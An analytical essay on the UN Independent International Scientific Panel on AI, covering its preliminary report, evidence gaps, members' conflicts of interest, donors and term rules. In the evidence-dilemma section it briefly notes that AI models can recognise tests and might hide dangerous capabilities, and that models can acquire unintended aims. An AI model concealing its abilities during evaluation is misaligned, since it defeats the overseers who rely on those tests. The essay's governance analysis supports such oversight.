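The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is 46 pages long, excluding references, and has four parts. The first defines AI and explains why governments need an independent assessment now. The second sets out the eight main findings, and the third goes through the evidence field by field. The fourth covers gaps in the evidence, the limits of the mandate and the Panel's next steps.

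The assessment finds that AI development is concentrated. Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 such models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The members conclude that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release are made inside private firms.

The members also found that the same technology can have different effects in different places. Among American workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by roughly 15% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other work. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members attribute the difference to the two countries' institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers one age group in certain jobs, so the two studies may have partly measured different things.

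A 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye is the report's best example of why design matters. Researchers randomly assigned the students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor that gave hints and step-by-step guidance, or without AI. During practice, the chatbot group did 48% better than the group without AI, and the tutor group did 127% better. In a later test, the chatbot group did worse than the group without AI, a harm that practice scores alone would not have revealed. The guided tutor reduced this harm.

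AI developers train and test their models on only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The members estimate that more than 1,000 languages now have enough data and digital infrastructure for AI developers to include them properly.

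Some of the report's numbers on AI capabilities were out of date within months. The members cited research in which the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI agents already do some of the days-long programming tasks that the members had written they would "soon" do.

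The report also cites a test of AI research skills in which agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour ones. METR now finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization. The report mentions gold medals for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Huawei and Xiaohongshu have since announced perfect scores at the 2026 contest (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, July 2026). The members had expected such progress and warned that their older results were "a floor, not a ceiling".

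The report shows signs of the rush to publish. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economics section gives the starting year as 1940 and makes clear that the figure applies only to the United States. Anyone who reads only the summary is likely to mistake an American statistic for a global one. That could be quite a few people, because the UN's page offers the full report only in English and French, and just the summary in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish.

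### The evidence dilemma

The report's central idea is what the panel calls the "evidence dilemma", for which it cites the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

Part of the delay comes from the slow pace of research, but the members also explain why AI has become harder to measure:

- Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and governments mainly see the results that companies choose to share.
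- A model may have memorized the answers to a public test during training.
- Some tests are now so easy that they can't tell a very capable model from a better one.
- Models can sometimes recognize a test, so a dangerous model might hide what it can do.
- AI agents work for long periods with many tools, and researchers have few good methods for testing that.

At the June briefing, Bengio said a government in this position can err by spending effort to prevent a harm that would never have happened, or by ignoring a risk for lack of proof and then ending up in trouble. Which mistake is worse depends on the case. Needless paperwork for a translation app does far less harm than failing to prevent a major cyberattack, but a needless ban on a medical tool could lead to deaths.

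The members consider the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". They suggest harder tests that resemble real work, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. These measures would shorten the delay but not eliminate it, since incidents, for example, can only be reported after they happen.

### What the members could not answer

In section 4.1, the members list seven areas in which they can't yet draw confident conclusions. Some are familiar disputes over growth, jobs and biological weapons, but two others get less attention. Nobody has a full picture of the AI supply chain, from mines and chip factories to the workers who label data and the disposal of old hardware. Researchers also don't understand how millions of private conversations with chatbots together affect a society. They have only snapshots from usage records and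 individual cases of harm.

The growth forecasts in the report's economics section vary widely. Cautious estimates are that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while intermediate ones are that it will raise GDP by 5% to 7% in that time. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The members don't say which forecast is most likely, but they cite a survey of experts in which the median economist expected AI to add about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030.

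Section 4.2 restates the exclusion of military AI. In section 4.3, alongside plans for more briefs and consultations, the members write that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This goes further than resolution 79/325, which has the co-chairs listen to governments but doesn't let governments assign work. The offer may help the Panel stay useful, and the IPCC also takes questions from governments. But the Panel's 40 members are volunteers with limited time, and if governments send many tasks, they will have less of it for problems that no government wants to raise.

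### A definition without developers

Eryk Salvaggio, writing in Tech Policy Press on 16 July, supported his complaint about the missing developers by comparing the Panel's definition of AI with three earlier ones. The table shows the wording most relevant to his argument.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Whether someone designed its autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "designed to operate" |
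| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate" |
| The Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Salvaggio also objects to the Panel's statements that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and "learn from experience". In his view, this wording makes software sound like a living thing and draws attention to what a system can do and away from who built it that way. He thinks governments around the world will use the report as a reference and could repeat this omission in their policies. He adds that warnings about extremely powerful AI serve as free advertising for the companies that sell it.

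He is right about the wording, but the rest of the report is better than he suggests. The Panel discusses the power of private developers at length and writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". There is also a good reason to drop the phrase "human-defined objectives". Developers train a model to behave in certain ways, but it can pick up aims that nobody intended, which is one of the Panel's greatest concerns.

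That defence explains why the OECD changed its wording in 2023, but not why the Panel left out objectives altogether. A panel worried about AI systems with the wrong goals could be expected to mention goals when defining AI. A short phrase would fix both problems, for example "systems that people design and train to pursue objectives, which may differ from the ones intended".

The Panel does not appear to have replied to Salvaggio. Its September press release on the Hugging Face breach partly addresses his concern, because Bengio says in it that the incident raises serious questions about how AI agents "are currently trained". But the Panel also says in the release that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", without saying who overlooked them.

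### Geneva and the next report

The Panel expected more than 30 of its 40 members to attend the Global Dialogue in Geneva. El Salvador's representative, a co-chair of the Dialogue, had told the General Assembly that the organizers wanted to involve Panel members in the thematic discussions as well as the session on the report. Delegations had only five days to read the report before the Dialogue opened.

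The Dialogue does not vote on the report or negotiate its wording, so there is no formal record of which findings governments accepted. Published reactions from researchers differed. The analysis from Fudan University praised the members' consensus, while the Umeå researchers questioned how the Panel had reached it.

Since Geneva, the Panel has published two thematic briefs, in September and November. Its first full annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the CADE Project. That gives the members about ten months from when the preliminary report was published.

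## What serving in a personal capacity requires and whether it secures independence

Every member of the Panel serves in a personal capacity. In practice, this means they promise not to take instructions about the work from a government, an employer or anyone else. The promise has some value, but members keep their existing employers and research funders, and outsiders can't see most of the checks on those ties.

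### A promise not to take instructions

The members are "experts on mission", the UN's term for people who do a job for it without joining its staff. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each "declared and promised not to seek or accept instructions" about their duties from any government or other source. UN regulations from 2002 also govern their conduct.

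Suppose a technology company dislikes a sentence about the risks of releasing AI models openly and tells a member it employs to get the sentence removed. The member would have to refuse. The words "not to seek" also rule out calling a ministry to ask what line to take. For a diplomat, by contrast, following instructions from the capital is a large part of the job.

However, the promise binds only the member, not a government or company that tries to give the member instructions. Resolution 79/325 sets no penalty for such attempts.

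The rule also means that members' work on the Panel doesn't commit their organizations to its findings. The report's disclaimer says that nothing in it represents the official views of any organization to which a member belongs. For example, the fact that a Google researcher worked on the findings doesn't mean that Google has accepted them.

The members are also independent of the UN itself, as Guterres told them in March. The UN recommended them and supplies their staff, so their independence from it depends heavily on the rule that it can't review or approve their findings.

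### The ties that remain

The post is unpaid, so members need another source of income. Most work at universities, but some have close links to governments. Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, according to the United Nations list of members. Members like these know what officials can use, which helps a panel that writes for officials, but they may also have to judge evidence about a policy they helped shape.

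Governments also nominated some of the members. The UN had to give "due consideration" to government nominees, but neither its list of members nor its FAQ shows which of the 40 were nominated this way. One known case is Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia nominated and Ukraine objected to at the appointment vote. Nominating a member gives a state no right to instruct them, but the member may still feel obliged to that state.

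Research funding is harder to trace than a salary. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, followed British public money to two organizations that Bengio founded:

- In April 2025, the UK government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, without competition, to supply researchers and writers for the International AI Safety Report.
- LawZero received a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project that Bengio leads. It came from the Alignment Project, a programme of the UK's AI Security Institute that also draws on industry and philanthropic money. Bengio sat on the programme's advisory board.

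The grant went to LawZero, not to Bengio. A British minister told the House of Lords that the board had no role in choosing grants, but the minister did not say what interests board members had declared or whether any had stepped aside. Kahl says explicitly that these are questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio.

The UK government questions Bengio at the General Assembly and also pays for research at an organization he helps to run, though none of this lets it tell him what to write.

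He also has a professional interest. In the Panel's September press release, he expressed doubts about how AI agents are trained, and if governments share those doubts, they have more reason to fund work like LawZero's on safer designs. He had warned about AI for years before he founded LawZero, so he probably believes what he says. Still, a reader would want to know about the connection, and the press release identifies him only as the Panel's co-chair and a Turing Award laureate.

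Ties like these can matter even if nobody gives an instruction. A scientist who hopes to renew a grant may soften a sentence without being asked, and perhaps without noticing. Ressa seemed to be describing this kind of influence when she told the General Assembly about "the pull of a heavily industry-funded field" and the pull of governments, according to UN Transcripts. She said the members had felt both and had "held the line", but she gave no examples in that speech.

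### The argument over a link to governments

Governments knew about these pressures when they designed the Panel, but they disagreed about what to do. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link to governments, which the Global North opposed, and a bigger part in nominating the experts.

The drafts moved towards the northern position. The May 2025 version still had the partly elected appointment committee and would have had the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue pass participants' suggestions to the Panel, CADE reported at the time. The next version dropped the committee and for the first time named independence as a principle of the Panel's work, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The final text does not provide for the Dialogue to pass suggestions to the Panel. Governments still vote on the list and can question the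 Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year, and their nominees still receive "due consideration".

The northern countries reasonably feared that if governments could guide a scientific panel, a powerful government could press it to drop an inconvenient subject.

But closing the formal channel of influence leaves the informal ones open, and rich countries have more of those. Their universities and companies employ many of the members, including some from poorer countries, and their governments have more research money to give out. A small state with no member on the Panel and no laboratories to fund has only its three minutes to speak in the General Assembly. On this view, the developing countries were asking for a weaker and more visible form of the influence that rich countries already had.

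There was much less disagreement about large technology companies. Oweke writes that governments widely agreed on the need to protect the Panel from them. Industry funds a lot of AI research, and this funding favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society. Some of the companies have also been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

Little of this agreement reached the final text. The UN General Assembly set no limit on how many members may come from industry. The resolution mentions the private sector only once, in a paragraph that encourages it to donate.

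### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, but he doesn't name them. Four people on the United Nations list fit the description:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral of France leads work on AI research and healthcare at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel of Germany is a research director at Meta, where he works on the democratic governance of advanced AI and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.
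- Silvio Savarese of Italy is chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells business software, and a professor at Stanford.

Savarese is the least certain match because of his Stanford post, but nobody else on the list fits better.

None of the four members who work for companies is American, and both of the Panel's American members are university professors. The cap of two members per nationality therefore doesn't limit the presence of American companies. The cap of two per affiliation has little effect either, because each of the four works for a different firm. Under these rules, all 40 members could have come from industry.

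According to their profiles, seven other members run, work for or helped to found companies, not counting Ressa's news site. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, and Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, though he has directed Zhejiang Lab since 2023. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner at Ghamut, an AI services firm. These seven bring the total to eleven, just over a quarter of the Panel. The profiles are only a few lines long and don't mention shareholdings, so they don't show who has a financial interest in a former employer.

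There is a good case for including company scientists, because much of what governments want to know about AI happens inside companies, and a panel without anyone from industry might misjudge it. The EU nevertheless excludes them from its own scientific panel, whose members must "remain independent of any AI provider", according to the European Commission. The EU panel supports enforcement of the AI Act, so a company's employee could end up helping to investigate their employer. Including company scientists is less risky for the UN's Panel because it enforces nothing.

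*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, the Oxford proposal of May 2025, offered a compromise that would have allowed at most three experts with industry ties in each working group and given companies a separate advisory council. The UN's Panel has not published the membership of its working groups, so outsiders can't tell whether it would meet even that limit. In a group of five or six, two members from industry could have a lot of influence.

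The preliminary report's executive summary cites AlphaFold as an example of AI's benefits to science. It says that AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and that over 3 million researchers use the results. Barral works at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold. Almost any group of scientists would have picked the same example, so its inclusion is poor evidence of bias. But a reader can't find out whether Barral drafted the passage, checked it for mistakes or had nothing to do with it.

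The September brief on OpenAI is a harder case. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, while Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it. Three members therefore worked for companies with a commercial interest, though not the same one, in how harshly the Panel judged OpenAI. The press release doesn't mention whether they recused themselves or took a full part.

### Which safeguards outsiders can check

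The table lists the main safeguards. Most come from the resolution, but the limits on meetings and documents are the Panel's own.

| Safeguard | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Promise not to seek or accept instructions | They know that members made it, but not whether everyone keeps it |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest, at nomination and afterwards | No, because the declarations are not public |
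| At most two members per nationality | Yes |
| At most two members per affiliation | Mostly, though short profiles may leave out secondary posts |
| No UN employees | Mostly, for the same reason |
| Limits on who may attend meetings and see documents | No |
| Donations must be public | Only the donors' names |

Disclosure is the most important safeguard for the ties described above. Members must declare financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. The United Nations FAQ repeats this duty and says that it "helps to ensure" impartial advice, but neither the FAQ nor the resolution specifies who reads the declarations or what happens when one reveals a problem.

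Kahl gives a more reassuring account. He writes that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating the members and agreed on measures where necessary, including recusal, and he presents this as an example of good practice. If he is right, some members may already have agreed to stay out of certain discussions.

That would be a real safeguard, but the public doesn't know which members agreed to step aside, or from what, so it can't connect the safeguard to anything in the reports. An assessment before nomination also can't cover later events. When the UN reviewed the candidates in the winter of 2025–26, it couldn't have asked who should stay out of a brief about an incident at OpenAI the following summer.

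Private meetings help members speak freely, but that reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the declarations. Companies and foundations already know whom they employ or pay, so publishing the declarations would mainly inform everyone else.

### How other scientific bodies handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues at Umeå compare the Panel with three international bodies that also rely on outside experts. The table adds the EU's scientific panel on AI, based on the European Commission's (2025) call for experts.

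| Body | What happens to experts' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search a database of individual forms |
| EU scientific panel on AI | The Commission publishes the selected members' declarations on a website |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews confidential forms |
| UN Panel on AI | The UN assessed them before nomination, according to Kahl, and has published none |

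The UN Panel's approach is closest to the IPCC's, although there is no sign that the Panel has a standing committee. People may be more candid on confidential disclosure forms. But the IPCC has checks that the Panel lacks, including outside scientists who review its drafts. Because outsiders have fewer chances to catch bias in the Panel's work, the Panel has more reason to tell them which members may have conflicts of interest.

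The European Medicines Agency may be the better model. Its experts judge products in which companies have invested heavily, and the Panel's members increasingly do something similar. Tucker and colleagues favour the agency's more open approach because the Panel warns about concentrated power in its report.

The EU's AI panel shows that publication can work for AI scientists too. Its members serve "in a personal capacity", like members of the UN panel, and may not delegate their duties. They must declare anything that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update their declarations whenever those circumstances change.

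According to Kahl, Bengio also sits on the EU panel. The Commission's rules should therefore make his declaration for that panel public, while the one he gave to the UN remains private. It's hard to see what the UN gains from keeping it private.

### Four donors and no amounts

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources. At the February press conference where Guterres presented the 40 names, Sherwin Bryce-Pease, a South African broadcast journalist, pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue. He asked how a system with no money would support the Panel. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be many ways to fund something of such global interest.

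The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without their contributions.

The report gives no amounts. As Tucker and colleagues point out, it also doesn't separate money from help in kind or mention any conditions. Whether this satisfies the resolution is debatable, because the resolution requires *contributions* to be public and the report lists only the contributors' names.

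How much each of the four donors gave matters for the Panel's independence. If each gave a quarter of the money, the Panel could probably survive losing any one of them, but if one gave nine-tenths, the Panel would have a strong reason not to upset it.

The most visible help came from Spain, which offered in February to host the first in-person meeting, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members met in Madrid in April. Hosting gives a government some publicity and a chance to address the scientists, as Prime Minister Sánchez did, but no say in the report.

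The Umeå researchers find it awkward that a panel warning about a few rich economies and firms controlling AI depends on three rich governments and a private fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". They add that this is not evidence of capture. It may just reflect who could afford to help. The donors don't include the United States or China, the two countries with the most at stake in what the Panel says about concentration.

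Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed in a note at the end that it has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network. The note doesn't give an amount either, but it lets readers judge the connection for themselves.

### The Byline Times investigation

The most serious public challenge to the Panel's independence came from the British outlet Byline Times on 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on OpenAI. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges that the "supposedly independent" Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

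The headline doesn't make clear what the UN meant by this acknowledgement. It could mean that some members have conflicts and that the UN manages them, which would match Kahl's account of assessments and recusals. The resolution requires members to declare conflicts, and it would be very unusual for a panel of 40 prominent AI scientists to have none. The acknowledgement could also mean that a member hid a tie or took part in a decision after promising to stay out, which would be far more damaging.

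The kind of tie also matters. A donor who financed an AI company is separate from the company, and a gift to OpenAI in its early years as a non-profit is different from shares the donor still owns. A member whose laboratory depends on a current shareholder would have a real conflict, but one who spoke at a conference that shareholder helped pay for probably wouldn't.

The Panel's published documents support part of the concern about its independence. They show that it relies on private as well as government money and that some members work for AI companies, but they don't show a donor asking for a change to a report or a member making one to please a donor. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the Panel's list of donors.

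However, that list would omit many of the ties that matter. The duty to publish contributions covers gifts to the Panel and the Global Dialogue, but not grants to a member's own institute. If a foundation with money in an AI company also funded a member's laboratory, the tie would appear only in that member's declaration, which the public can't read. This is the strongest reason to take the allegation seriously even without proof of influence. It also means that members who have done nothing wrong can't easily show it.

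The September brief offers some evidence of the Panel's independence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the incident was no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today, a finding that an investor in OpenAI would not have welcomed. But criticism of one company doesn't rule out a conflict of interest involving its rivals.

### Recusal rules and pooled money

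Tucker and colleagues proposed remedies in July, before the Byline Times article. They want comprehensive declarations from every member and full details of all donations, including amounts and conditions. They consider disclosure alone insufficient, so they also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal and attention to the balance of each group of authors.

Recusal is difficult in a group of five because the member with the conflict is often the one who knows the subject best. A softer rule could let such members answer questions and correct factual errors, but not draft the relevant passage or decide on it. Barral, for example, could explain how AlphaFold works, while someone else decided what to write about it in the report.

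The committee would also need at least some people from outside the Panel. Ressa told the General Assembly that the members had started as strangers and were "coming out as friends", according to UN Transcripts. Their friendship probably helps with the drafting, but it makes it hard for them to rule on each other's finances.

The Umeå researchers suggest replacing national donations for particular purposes with a common fund, or money set aside for the Panel as a whole. No government's support would then be tied to a particular report or event. But donors like to have something to show for their money. A ministry may find it easier to justify paying for a retreat in its own capital than a transfer to a shared account, and in June Bengio was still asking governments to pay for more retreats. Pooling also wouldn't help much if most of the money came from one donor, so the UN would still have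 to publish how much each donor gave.

Tucker and colleagues assign these reforms to member states and the UN Secretariat, which could take a long time to agree on them. In the meantime, the resolution does not prevent the 40 members from publishing their own declarations.

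## What the three-year term allows and where it may be cut short

All 40 Panel members serve the same term, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD. That probably gives them time to present three reports, counting the preliminary one. But resolution 79/325 has no rules for reappointing members, replacing those who leave or staggering their terms. The General Assembly may decide on the Panel's future in autumn 2027, when the members will still have more than a year to serve.

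### What the resolution leaves out

The UN General Assembly's phrase "selected for a term of three years" applies to the Panel's members, not to the Panel itself. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports that the Panel will operate for an "initial three-year term", but the resolution gives the Panel no end date, and the United Nations FAQ calls it a "standing" mechanism. For the Panel to continue its work, the Assembly will have to appoint or reappoint members by February 2029.

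The resolution doesn't prevent the Assembly from choosing the same people again. It's less clear how a second selection would start, because the resolution provides for one open call by the Secretary-General and one list of 40 names.

Resignations may cause trouble sooner. The work is unpaid and has taken more time than the members expected. If three left each year, only 31 would remain at the end of the term. Even one departure would matter in a working group of five or six, or among the three members from Eastern Europe. Filling a single seat through an open call, a recommendation and a vote by the Assembly would be slow, and the resolution doesn't mention a reserve list.

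Members may also change jobs. The limit of two people per affiliation covers "selected candidates", so it seems to apply only at appointment. Princeton already has two members. If a third member moved there in 2027, it's unclear whether anyone would have to leave the Panel.

The members' terms also all end on the same day. The Panel appears to have published no rules of procedure, so new members could read its reports but would have to learn how it works from people who had just left. Neither the resolution nor the FAQ contains a rule for any of these cases.

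### How the drafts settled the term

An early "zero draft", dated 19 March 2025, did provide for renewal and staggered terms. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced it clause by clause in its comments to the negotiators (ICC, 2025). The draft proposed an Expert Committee of 20 people to run the Panel and an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to its work. Members of both would have served three years, renewable once, except that the first group of experts would have served two.

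If both committees had started together, the experts' terms would have ended after two, five and eight years, and the advisers' after three, six and nine. The committees would never have changed members in the same year, so newcomers would always have had experienced colleagues.

The table shows the term as set out in the later drafts. It draws on the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which preceded the zero draft, and on CADE's summary of the May version.

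| Text, 2025 | Members | Term | Review in the 82nd session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Not specified | Not specified | Structure "may be reviewed" |
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts, 40 advisers | Three years, renewable once; two years for the first experts | Required |
| First revision, 15 May | 40 | Three years | Required |
| Second revision, 4 June | 40 | Three years | Required |
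| Third revision, 24 June | 40 | Three years | Assembly "may" decide on continuation |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | 40 | Three years | Same |
| Resolution, 26 August | 40 | Three years | Same |

The negotiators don't appear to have explained publicly why they dropped renewal and staggering. The simplest explanation for dropping staggering is that it depended on having two committees, and by May there was only one panel. The renewal clause may have been lost when the text was simplified, since CADE found that the June draft had fewer details about the Panel than earlier versions. Or governments may have disagreed about it. In a letter accompanying the June draft, the diplomats leading the talks said they had used governments' edits and "bridging proposals" to deal with points of divergence (United Nations, 2025).

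Governments had one more chance to restore these provisions. On 17 July, Chan Valverde (2025) and her fellow negotiator circulated what they called the final draft and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The text still changed after that. The adopted resolution restored the limit of two members per nationality and the "due consideration" for government nominees, both of which the UN General Assembly's July draft had dropped, but left the term unchanged.

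One argument against renewable terms is that a member who wants a second term needs the Secretary-General's recommendation and the votes of governments, and so has a reason not to upset either. The EU accepted this risk for its own AI panel, whose members have a "renewable 24-month term", according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

Staggered terms would avoid this drawback. In 2029 the Assembly could appoint 20 people for two years and 20 for four, then appoint all later members for a single four-year term. Half the seats would change every two years, and nobody would have to seek reappointment.

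### Three reports at most, and probably not a fourth

The members have to present their annual report at the Global Dialogue, so how many reports they can present depends on when the Dialogues take place.

| Date | Event | Months into the term |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Preliminary report, Dialogue in Geneva | 5 |
| May 2027 | First full report, Dialogue in New York | 15 |
| September 2027 | 82nd session of the General Assembly opens | 19 |
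| 2028, date not set | Second full report, Dialogue in Geneva | Between 23 and 34 |
| 11 February 2029 | Term ends | 36 |
| 2029, date not set | Dialogue in New York | Probably after the term |

The resolution ties the Dialogue to a particular event only in 2026 and 2027. After that, the Dialogue has to alternate between Geneva and New York, which puts the 2029 session in New York. If that session is again held alongside the UN's science and technology forum, it will be around May, three months after the panel's members leave.

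Someone would still have to write the 2029 report. The departing members could finish it in January, but their successors would then present work that wasn't their own. If the successors started from nothing on 12 February, they would have 80 days before the Dialogue, assuming it opened on 3 May as it will in 2027. The first members had 139 days between their appointment and publication, which was hardly enough. Extending the old term by a few months would be simpler, but the Assembly would have to agree.

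The appointments came 170 days after the resolution, so at the same pace the UN would also have to start recruiting by late August 2028 to avoid a gap.

Because members serve only three years, some of the Panel's early decisions have greater drawbacks than they would for a permanent group. The members had good reasons to publish a limited first report, but it was probably one of only three they will present. They have about ten months to prepare the next one. If the 2028 Dialogue is again in July, they will have about 14 months for the last, which should make it the most thorough.

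Postponing outside consultation has more serious consequences. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left it until after the July report, and in June Bengio said only that a mechanism for it was possible. According to UN Transcripts, Estonia asked how the Panel would engage with the wider scientific community after the Dialogue, and the UK asked for more detail about the mechanism, but neither co-chair explained how it would work. If the mechanism starts in early 2027, outside experts will have little time to comment before the May report, and the 2028 report could be the only one they review properly.

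Diplomats, UN officials and experts met a week before the Panel's members were appointed. The United Nations Foundation's summary of their meeting, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), lists peer review among the core requirements for the Panel. It also says that effective scientific panels have a small, empowered writing team, broad but structured advice from other experts, and a clear process for handling comments. The Panel's editorial group does part of the writing team's job, but the expert advice and the process for handling comments still need to be organized.

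The term also limits how much the members can learn from their own list of evidence gaps. Suppose a foundation read the July report and decided to pay for a study of AI and jobs in Bangladesh. Finding researchers, collecting a year of data and publishing the results could easily take until 2028, so the members could use the results only in their last report. Similarly, if the Panel starts measuring a risk yearly in 2027, these members can repeat the measurement only once.

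Thematic briefs are more flexible because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't have to wait for a Dialogue to publish them. The Panel released its first thematic brief less than three months after the preliminary report, and the members could publish another in the last week of their term.

### The review in the 82nd session

Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue. It would do so during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

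The draft of 4 June 2025 required governments to review the work of the Panel and the Dialogue ("shall be reviewed") but did not mention ending it. The UN General Assembly's draft of 24 June made the review optional but made their continuation subject to a decision.

The United Nations FAQ schedules the review for 2027. The session in which the review takes place opens four months after that year's Dialogue in May, although the FAQ describes the Dialogue and the session as "coinciding". Governments should therefore have the preliminary report, the first full report and several briefs to judge by, but not the 2028 report.

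If the Assembly continues the existing terms, the members should be able to serve until February 2029. It could also settle reappointment, vacancies and staggered terms in the same decision, well before anyone has to leave.

An amendment could be harder on members who are partway through their term. If governments gave themselves the right to approve each report's summary, they could apply that rule to the 2028 report, although the members had agreed to serve under different terms, or they could wait for the next group of members. The resolution doesn't settle which. A member who objected could resign, but then someone would have to work out how to replace them.

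Governments already differ on how fixed the arrangement is. At the June briefing, India called the terms of reference "a carefully negotiated balance" and urged strict adherence to them. Costa Rica, which had helped lead the negotiations, said it did not see them as "a finished architecture".

If the Assembly makes no decision, the more natural reading is that the Panel carries on, since the clause uses the word "may" and nothing else in the resolution gives the Panel an expiry date. The members would then finish their term, and the Assembly would still have to fill 40 seats by February 2029. One could also argue that the terms would lapse because governments had failed to continue them.

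The Assembly seems unlikely to close the Panel, since it voted 117 to 2 for the Panel's members. If it did so in December 2027, the members would lose the last 14 months of their term and would have published only one full report.

The Panel's first full report will come out a few months before governments may decide whether the Panel continues, so its members may write more cautiously to avoid offending anyone. The pressure on each member is probably modest, since they are unpaid. A report too cautious to be useful would also weaken the case for keeping the Panel.

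### A question about the work plan

At the June briefing, the UK asked how the Panel was developing its work plan and how it would prioritize research questions "across its 3-year mandate". The co-chairs' closing replies covered other subjects, including AI agents, languages and child safety. Ressa's late reply to the UK covered only the International AI Safety Report.

The Assembly's President had invited written questions, so the UK may have received an answer privately. No later public answer has been found. The preliminary report's section on next steps lists thematic briefs, without dates or an order, and includes a promise to take the Dialogue's results into account. The panel's web page also lists the report for May 2027 but doesn't mention 2028.

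A plan would help people outside the Panel. If researchers knew that the 2028 report would focus on jobs, they could try to finish relevant studies in time. A government with few experts could decide which Dialogue to prepare for most. The Panel would have to leave room in the plan for unexpected events, since nobody at the June briefing could have planned for September's brief on the Hugging Face breach.

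The coming review may explain some of the delay, because the members can't easily promise a programme for 2028 when governments could change the mandate before then. But they could publish a provisional plan and revise it after the review.

### Existing resources

The zero draft called for the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat to provide "the necessary support". By June, the UN General Assembly draft had added "within existing resources and mandate". The adopted resolution has almost the same limit, so the UN has to support the Panel with money and staff it already has, and anything more depends on voluntary contributions.

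This limit clearly matters for meetings in person. Bengio called further retreats like the one in Madrid "vital" when he appealed to governments for money in June. Even with one three-day retreat for each report, the members would meet in person for only nine days over three years.

The 2027 review could make it harder to raise money for the Panel. A government asked in the summer of 2027 to pay for a retreat the following spring may prefer to wait until it knows whether the Panel will continue. The members could then lose some of the time they need for the 2028 report, even if the Assembly later renews the Panel on the same terms.
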